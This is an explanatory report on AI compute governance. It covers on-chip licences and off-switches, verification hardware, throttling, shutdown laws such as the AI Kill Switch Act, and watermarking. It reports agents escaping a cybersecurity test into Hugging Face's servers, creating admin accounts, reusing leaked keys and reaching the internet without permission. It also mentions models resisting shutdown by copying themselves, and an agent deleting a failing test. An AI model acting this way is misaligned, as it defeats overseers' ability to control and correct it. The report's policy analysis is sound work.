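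Firmware is a weak point too. Chips such as the H100 check the manufacturer's signature on firmware and can refuse to go back to an earlier version. But if the manufacturer signs a flawed version, owners who have not installed a later one can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Getting the licensing firmware onto chips already sold is also difficult. Petrie suggests legally requiring the update or, failing that, making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

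A determined attacker could also tamper with the chip physically. Petrie argues that the equipment is expensive and the work is hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise presents periodic authorisation as a supplement to export controls, meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to provide perfect security.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design that builds the control into the chip's circuitry, using thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across the chip. Each block does a routine but essential job, such as routing data, and stops when its own allowance runs out. Attackers in computer security usually need to succeed only once, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

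The blocks work as a dead man's switch. Their allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, and they need fresh permission to continue. A smuggler could defeat a switch that waited for an "off" signal by keeping the chip offline in a shielded room. To get permission, a block generates a random number and the regulator signs a licence valid only for that number, so licences can't be reused. The chip holds only the regulator's public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract.

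Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret private project with $1 billion to spend on unlocking at least 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that possesses the chips is a more ambitious goal.

The design also creates a new danger for lawful owners. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, every chip that depended on them would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups kept in widely separated places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't halt a data centre. A flaw in the blocks could also shut out legitimate users, and a firmware update couldn't fix it because the blocks are built into the chip's circuitry.

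### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Licences are poorly suited to an agreement between rival governments. If two states promised to limit the size of their training runs, each would want proof from the other, but neither would want foreign inspectors studying its models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical substitute for a neutral inspector. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work.

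*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system that encloses each AI chip, or a group of chips, together with a guarantee processor, which monitors the chip's use and checks it against agreed rules. Petrie and Aarne favour putting this processor in the network controller, the component that connects the chip to the rest of the data centre. There it can inspect, block or encrypt the data going in and out. The processor is far simpler than an AI chip, so its designers could publish the full design without revealing the chipmaker's secrets. Suspicious governments could then take processors at random, dismantle them and compare them with the published design.

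The enclosure protects the equipment from physical interference, and it comes in two versions. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. Seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material might be enough. This version suits an agreement in which each side only needs to know whether the other has cheated. It doesn't prevent a government from openly breaking the seals and using the chips as it likes.

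A self-disabling enclosure is meant to prevent that. Sensors detect an intrusion, for example through a fine wire mesh whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts it. The system then erases its secret keys and destroys the chip, for example with a voltage surge. It needs a battery to keep the sensors working when the power is off. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip, and repairs are difficult because nobody may open the enclosure. The enclosure also has to let out the heat from chips that use as much as 1,200 watts each. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

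### Proving a limit without showing the work

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Counting the operations on each chip would not be enough, because the developer could claim that most of them went on other work. Petrie and Aarne propose a log that travels with the data:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor starts a log with its own count at zero.
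2. As the chip works, its guarantee processor adds the operations to that count.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a copy of its whole log.
4. The receiving processor adds any entries that it lacks. Where it already has an entry for a chip, it keeps the higher count.
5. When training ends, the processor adds up the entries that contributed to the model. If the total is under the limit, it signs a certificate to that effect.

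The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the data the chips already exchange.

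The other government receives only the certificate, not the exact total, the model or the training data. It must trust that the processor ran the right program and that nobody tampered with it, so the proof is only as reliable as the published design and the enclosure.

Data from outside the system leaves a loophole, because a developer could stop just short of the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it later as "data" for a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect samples of incoming data, or that the processor could delay large files. They calculate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> by repeated restarts.

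An operation count is one of the easier things to check. The designers also hope to verify how a developer trained a model, or whether it passed a safety test, but some facts cannot be determined from the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for weaknesses in a computer system. The calculations may be the same whether the user means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

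### Who may change the rules

A guarantee processor could simply produce certificates when the owner wants them. It could also enforce rules, such as by stopping a training run that exceeds a certain size. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set those rules; the possibilities range from the chip's owner to a group of states.

Group control would work through signatures. The processor's firmware would list the approved signers and how many of them must agree to a change. When an update arrived, the processor would ignore duplicate and unknown signatures and install the update only if enough valid ones remained. With five governments on the list and a requirement of four, no single government could change the rules or block a change that the other four wanted. Major changes could need more signatures than minor ones, and an update could also change the list of signers.

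Owners might decline to install a rule they disliked, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the system with usage licences. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run, and a chip that missed an update would soon stop working. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval.

This gives whoever controls the updates the power to switch off other people's chips. One protection would be a minimum level of use, perhaps at reduced speed, that no later update could take away. But if the minimum version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

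Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind could be abused. They argue that chips set up only to verify claims would give governments no new means of coercion. That is true of the certificates, but the same processor can also enforce rules, so an owner would need assurance that a future update could not turn on enforcement.

### Throttling inside the chip

A chip that stops completely also stops other people's harmless work on it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University looked for ways to slow down language models while leaving other programs mostly unaffected. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running the main calculations that language models use to answer a request.

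These calculations have two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The two phases use memory differently, so a restriction that slows one may barely affect the other. The researchers restricted various parts of the chip's memory system and selected four methods. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, and the fourth acts on a smaller memory within each core. The table gives the loss of speed when they cut the resource to one-eighth or, for the delay, made it eight times as long. The number of flip-flops, circuits that each store a single bit, indicates how much new hardware each method needs.

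| What the throttle restricts | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Rate at which the L2 cache returns data | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% | None |

The additions are tiny for a chip with tens of billions of transistors, and they adapt circuits that designers already use for other purposes. A regulator who wanted to slow both phases would need at least two of the methods. The researchers also tested the throttles on six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. These programs slowed much less, except for one scientific program that relied heavily on the cores' own memory. Switching off some of the cores slowed nearly every program.

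The throttles for prefill took between about 5,000 and 80,000 clock cycles to settle at the new speed. Reducing the size of the cache was slowest, because old data stays there until new data replaces it. Even 80,000 cycles is only about 57 millionths of a second at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which does not fit its own figures.)

All these results come from a simulation. Nobody has built the throttles into a chip, and the researchers did not test them on training. An 80% loss of speed also makes a job take five times as long, so someone with five times as many chips could make up the difference. The claim that neither a human attacker nor an AI model could get around the throttle rests on the assumption that no one can alter the hardware or reach the controls through software.

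Ma and Forzani leave open who or what would activate the limit. They mention a detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour by a model, which would need advances in understanding how models work. Their alternative is a signed command from a trusted authority, but an owner could block it by disconnecting the chip. A usage licence would avoid that problem if the chip slowed down when its licence expired. A hospital that renewed late would then still have a service, though a slower one.

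### How long they would take to build

None of these controls is ready for a legislature to require. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licences, on-chip counting of operations and flexible guarantees as needing research and development. Two years earlier, Petrie had estimated that a firmware licence could be in use within 12 months. That estimate assumed that a manufacturer would do the work, but manufacturers have little reason to do so unless a law requires the licence or having it lets them sell in a market otherwise closed to them.

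| Design | Estimated time | Can existing chips have it? | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage licence in firmware | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, 12 to deploy | Yes, through an update | A design on paper, using security features that chips already have |
| Usage licence in new hardware | 2 to 4 years | No | Designs on paper, including the embedded off-switch |
| Flexible guarantees, retrofitted | 2 to 4 years if installation is straightforward | Yes, with added parts | A prototype that measures power use, but no complete system |
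| Flexible guarantees, built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | No | A design on paper |
| Throttling through memory | No estimate published | No | A simulation |

In the longest estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to get the new parts into all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips become too weak for the most advanced AI work. The same wait for older chips to fall behind would apply to new silicon for throttling or an off-switch.

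Petrie and Aarne propose a $10 million to $100 million research programme for the retrofitted version. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are somewhat more optimistic and think developers could design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips. They also point out that governments in a hurry can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors into data centres.

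### Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate cards

Nvidia has already sold processors that limited their own use, though for commercial reasons. In early 2021 people were buying its gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for performing large numbers of calculations. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the software for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half. Miners could instead buy a separate line of Nvidia processors that had no display outputs and were of no use to gamers.

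TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes Nvidia's claim that a "secure handshake" between the software, the chip and the firmware prevented removal of the card's limit on Ethereum mining. The card went on sale on 25 February. By mid-March, Nvidia had mistakenly released a version of its driver, the software that operates the card, with internal code that removed the limit in some configurations, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A later driver restored the limit.

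Nvidia then extended the limit to three more models, as Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. From late May, new cards of those models carried a "Lite Hash Rate" label so that buyers knew about the limit. Cards that customers already owned kept their full speed.

The limit officially lasted about 20 months but failed in practice well before that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* reports that several mining programs had broken it. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using calculations that needed graphics cards. The next month Nvidia released a driver that no longer applied the limit, which PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* describes as already pointless. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs*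 (2022) says the release notes did not mention the change and suggests that Nvidia may have wanted to clear unsold stock. No law required the limit, so Nvidia could drop it once it stopped being useful.

The case is not a direct test of usage licences. Nvidia's software had to recognise one kind of work among many, and miners had a strong incentive to disguise it. Petrie expects a licence to be simpler to build because it limits all work alike. The more ambitious guarantees would be vulnerable to the same disguise if they classified work by its outward pattern. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could keep altering a forbidden job until the processor accepted it.

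The accident of March 2021 matters for every design that relies on firmware, because Nvidia itself released the software that removed the limit, and a check on the manufacturer's signature would not have caught it. A chip can refuse to return to a faulty version only after its owner has installed a newer one, and an owner who benefits from the fault has no reason to update. Licences that required the newer version would give the owner a reason, unless the fault had also disabled the licence check.

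## Required shutdown capability

An operator has a shutdown capability if it maintains the technical means to throttle, suspend or stop an AI system. Unlike most on-chip controls, this needs no new hardware. A company that serves a model from data centres already decides how many chips run it and who may use it, so a legislature could require a shutdown capability now. The harder questions are which systems the requirement should cover, what counts as an emergency and who may order the operator to act.

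### Stopping a hosted model

A hosted model is a set of weights that the operator has copied onto many chips. People use it through an app, and other software sends it requests through a programming interface. Some of that software consists of agents, programs that call the model repeatedly and use tools between calls to carry out a task. Stopping such a model takes several steps:

1. **End inference.** The operator halts the requests in progress and accepts no new ones. An agent with no model to call cannot choose its next action.
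2. **Cut access.** The operator disables users' accounts and revokes any passwords or digital keys that agents hold for other systems. This matters because a script that an agent has already started can keep running without the model.
3. **Preserve the weights and records.** The operator moves the weights to restricted storage and saves the logs. Deleting everything would destroy the evidence of what went wrong.
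4. **Move dependent services to a backup.** This could be an earlier version, another company's model or human staff. If the danger allows, the operator should do this first.
5. **Look for leftovers.** Other copies of the model may still be running, and agents may have left accounts or programs behind.

OpenAI had to do most of this in July 2026, after agents running on its models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. A longer technical report from OpenAI describes the response.

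| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Received a security alert and began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and blocked the test from running at all |
| 23 July | Reported all work with the research model's family shut down, and locked the weights |
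| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family |

Stopping the model was less technically difficult than the ten days between the alert and the last shutdown suggest, because OpenAI began by stopping the test rather than the model. The stray checkpoint is better evidence of the difficulty, because a research company keeps many saved versions of its models and can't be sure it has stopped them all unless it knows where each one is running.

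### Where a shutdown falls short

An operator can switch off only the copies of a model that it controls, not those others make from published or stolen weights. T.J. Marlin, whose company sells AI security software, supports a shutdown law in principle but told Computer Weekly (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*) that criminals could use open or foreign copies beyond the reach of any American order.

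Switching off a model also doesn't undo what its agents have done. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared software store and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the first model would not have prevented this, so the second and fifth steps matter as much as the first.

A shutdown also affects the people and services that depend on the model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including users the order did not cover. The department lifted the controls later that month.

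A model might also resist being shut down. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to other servers to avoid shutdown. His statement appears in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Congressman Ted Lieu's office. A switch therefore has to work from somewhere the model cannot reach, which is hard to ensure. For example, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and an administrator can normally start and stop a cluster's work.

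Marlin thinks the main bottleneck is detection, and OpenAI's experience supports him. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert as one of several missed signals. OpenAI already had the tools to stop the test on 27 June, but it had no rule or person to determine that the alert was serious enough to do so.

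Marlin also warns that a false alarm could shut down a critical system, and that an attacker could steal the switch, fake a shutdown order or hold the switch for ransom. The operator therefore needs a secure way to check who is giving the order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department could order a shutdown, but the company would carry it out and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

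The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product incorporating one, if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

As computing gets cheaper, a new model would have to be larger to meet the first of these tests, because $100 million would buy more computing. The bill also does not specify whether to use prices at the time of training or current prices. If current prices apply, a model whose computing would cost $120 million today would drop out of coverage after prices fell 17%. The Secretary could correct this, because the bill requires annual updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems.

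Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

Under the bill, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures, including slowing the model, reducing its share of computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary could then leave these out, although Lieu's office describes the bill as also requiring the ability to throttle a system. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

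#### Incidents and emergency orders

The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.) There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
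- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category is very broad because its definition sets no minimum level of harm, although its examples are serious, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, so CISA could receive many reports of trivial faults.

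After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials then check compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

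The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition is denied if the Secretary doesn't respond. A company that uses the full 48 hours could therefore have its model switched off for a week before the petition is decided. The company can also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

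Fines run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that just met the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the system after 25 days. A company would have 30 days from discovery to fix minor violations and technical defects without penalty.

### Whether the bill would have covered the breach

Lieu's office said that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic episode, but this is doubtful for the breach. OpenAI used two models in the test, the unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The table applies the bill's criteria to each model.

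| Test in the bill | Research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million of computing | Probably, since OpenAI calls it comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably |
| Offered to others | No | Yes, though the test used a version with reduced safeguards |
| $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year | No | Not if the bill means this particular model, which was new in 2026 |
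| Incident outside structured testing | Disputable | Disputable |

The revenue test may be the most serious flaw. OpenAI could not have earned anything in 2025 from a model it first sold in 2026. Read literally, the bill exempts every model until the January after its release, and by then its developer may have replaced it. A more generous reading would treat a service such as ChatGPT as one continuing system, whatever model is behind it.

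It is unclear whether the exclusion for testing covers the breach. OpenAI (2026) said the breach happened during an internal evaluation, which suggests that it does. But the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. Without the exclusion, the breach would easily fit the loss-of-control category. Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable, because a company should be able to test whether its model resists shutdown without reporting an emergency each time it does. But Congress could limit the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test.

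The bill may fit the breach poorly because it was drafted before the breach was public. The copy on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so whoever wrote the definitions is very unlikely to have had it in mind. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part, and the breach then became the main public argument for it. The Secretary could extend coverage to unreleased models when updating the definitions, but the bill gives no similar power to redefine an incident, so only Congress could change the exclusion for testing.

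Even with better definitions, an order would have come too late, because the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI did not connect its models with it until 20 July. The duty to report might have helped more. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. If the bill had covered that episode, and if the team's knowledge had counted as the company's, a report would have been due by about 10 June. CISA would have had a month's warning, but it would still have had to recognise what the report meant.

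### Where the bill stands

Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Its prospects may be better next year. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Moran will co-chair a new group of House members on AI safety. But Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes two rival plans for a similar power. Representative Lori Trahan wants to let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Representative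 Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to hold a renewable federal charter, with inspectors who could order an emergency shutdown.

Several AI safety groups support Lieu's bill. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget in *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that she expects some opposition because the capability is costly to build and existing systems may lack it, but that the bill would cover few companies because of its revenue threshold. She also said some business customers already ask for similar powers in their contracts with AI suppliers. Those customers want to be able to stop a supplier's system when it misbehaves in their own operations, whereas the bill would let the government stop it for everyone.

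### California's SB 1047

California came closer to a shutdown law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, and also stopping the finished model and any versions derived from it if the developer controlled them.

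SB 1047 therefore covered unreleased models, which Lieu's bill would probably not cover. It also required a written safety plan describing the conditions under which the developer would order a full shutdown. Such a plan might have helped OpenAI's staff on 27 June, when they had to decide whether a strange alert justified stopping a test.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, objected strongly to the shutdown clause. A duty to stop every copy, including those on other people's computers, would in effect have forbidden them to publish the weights. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they feared that someone might shut it down. The final wording limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, which addressed both objections. But it also meant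 that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded, even though a dangerous model would be hardest to contain once its weights were published. Open-weight developers still had reason to oppose the bill, because it also required them to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause catastrophic harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its coverage. He argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The same criticism applies to Lieu's $100 million threshold. In 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but has no shutdown clause.

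### The stop function in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bases its shutdown rule on how people use a system. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or help to run critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

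This power is narrower than the American one. The person who presses the button works for the organisation using the system, such as a bank or a hospital, and can stop only that organisation's use of it. Everyone else can still use the underlying model. Article 14 also doesn't depend on the cost of training, so a cheap program that ranks job applicants needs a stop function, but an expensive general-purpose model needs one under this article only if it forms part of a high-risk system.

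The requirement for a "safe state" addresses the risk that shutting a system down will itself cause harm, which the term "kill switch" obscures. Halting a program that ranks job applications is safe enough, but if a program is balancing the load on a power grid, halting it may be more dangerous than letting it run. The designer therefore has to provide a fallback, such as a simpler controller or a handover to staff.

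Article 14 is already law, but its duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Britain's data-centre amendment

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system that it runs, in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the amendment with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members.

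The amendment is more specific than the American bill about preparation. If ministers made the regulations, data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure channel for receiving orders, and hold regular emergency exercises. The secure channel addresses Marlin's worry about forged orders, and the exercises would show whether the switch worked before anyone needed it. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. The Secretary of State would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials stepped in directly to close premises or turn off systems, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

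Sobel said in a debate on 2 June that the power would cover both AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and that the government could use it when there was enough evidence that things would go wrong (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). The wording does not clearly support either statement. An emergency exists only once a computer network has been compromised, although the catastrophe itself may still lie ahead. The AI system must also be one "made available" to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A laboratory's unreleased model would not meet that test or Lieu's.

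Switching off a data centre could also take down the systems of many unrelated customers, including hospitals and banks. The option of stopping a single AI system is therefore more usable, but it would do little about a model running in another country, even if British users were at risk.

The power is still a proposal. The government had not endorsed it when Sobel put it forward in May, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*. The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June. By September the bill was in the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar emergency powers, as ITPro reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

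### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

Financial regulators have more experience with mandatory stop controls. Trading firms use algorithms that can send thousands of orders a second, and a faulty one can do enormous damage before anyone works out what is wrong.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, switched on new software that it had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the change activated an obsolete function that kept sending orders to the market even after it had filled the customer's order. The system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

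According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against Knight, the firm's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which made matters worse. Knight's problem, like OpenAI's, was partly that people did not recognise a warning. The firm also had no clear procedure for disconnecting a system when staff did not know what was wrong with it.

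SEC Rule 15c3-5, in effect since 2011, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, with limited exceptions. The rule does not use the term "kill switch." The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

European rules are more explicit. Under RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the others. Its monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and its compliance staff must always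 be able to contact someone who can use the kill function.

This control was easier to accept than a shutdown order for AI, partly because the firm operates the switch itself. The firm also usually bears the losses from a runaway algorithm, so it has a strong reason to act early. The effect is also narrow. Cancelling unexecuted orders leaves the software intact, and customers can usually trade through another broker. Completed trades also remain in place, so even a prompt stop would not have rid Knight of the shares it had already bought by mistake.

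The comparison with trading firms is weaker on incentives. In July, the immediate victim was Hugging Face, while OpenAI would have lost research time by stopping the test. An AI developer may therefore wait longer than a trading firm would, which is a reason to let someone outside the company order the shutdown.

### Emergency orders to driverless cars

California law gives emergency officials some control over companies' driverless cars. San Francisco's fire department had complained of dozens of incidents in which the cars got in the way of its crews, and in 2024 the legislature passed AB 1777 in response. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

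The order tells the cars to move because a stationary car can be a hazard. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and added to the congestion. For a car, as for a power grid, the safe state depends on the situation, and cutting the power may not produce it.

The companies lose little by complying, because the order covers a few streets for the length of an emergency and the rest of the fleet keeps earning. Operators already use software to set where their cars may drive, so they can carry out the order with much the same tools. They also need state permits, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the authorities. And the person giving the order is typically responding to a fire or an accident that anyone can see, so the emergency is harder to dispute.

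An emergency over an AI model would seldom be so visible, and officials would have to rely heavily on the company's own records. But the order could be similarly limited. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary could direct a company to suspend one account or one pattern of use and leave the rest of the service running. The rules the Secretary chose to write would determine whether the company could also slow the model or disable a single dangerous capability. Without tools like these, an operator may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

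## Marks and blocks required in AI output

Most of the controls described so far are bills, research designs or duties that have not yet taken effect. The law already requires two others in many widely used AI products: a mark that lets software recognise AI-generated content, and a block that stops a system from producing banned images.

### Marks in files

The simplest mark is metadata, information that a file carries alongside its contents. A camera uses metadata to record the date of a photograph, and an image generator can use it to record that a machine made the picture. Because anyone can edit ordinary metadata, a consortium of companies developed C2PA, an open standard for signed metadata. The generator digitally signs a note about the image's origin so that software can detect any later change to it.

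The signature makes a note hard to forge but doesn't stop anyone from deleting a real one. A screenshot doesn't copy the note. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) also notes that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

To add an invisible watermark, the generator slightly changes an image's pixels in a pattern that a detection program can recognise. Because the mark is in the image itself, it can survive the loss of the metadata. A provider can also store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the image, and compare it with those of images found later.

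### How a text watermark works

People usually copy text without the file it came in, so a mark has to be in the words themselves. A language model scores every possible next token and picks one partly at random. Watermarking uses a secret key to influence that pick.

In 2023 Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published an influential way of doing this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Treating each token as a word, it works like this:

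1. The generator combines the secret key with the previous word to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured words and a "red" list of the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green word and picks the next word as usual.
4. It makes new lists for the word after that.

A detector with the same key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. If the green list always contains a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T words should contain about γT green words by chance. The detector compares the actual number, G, with that expectation:

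z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

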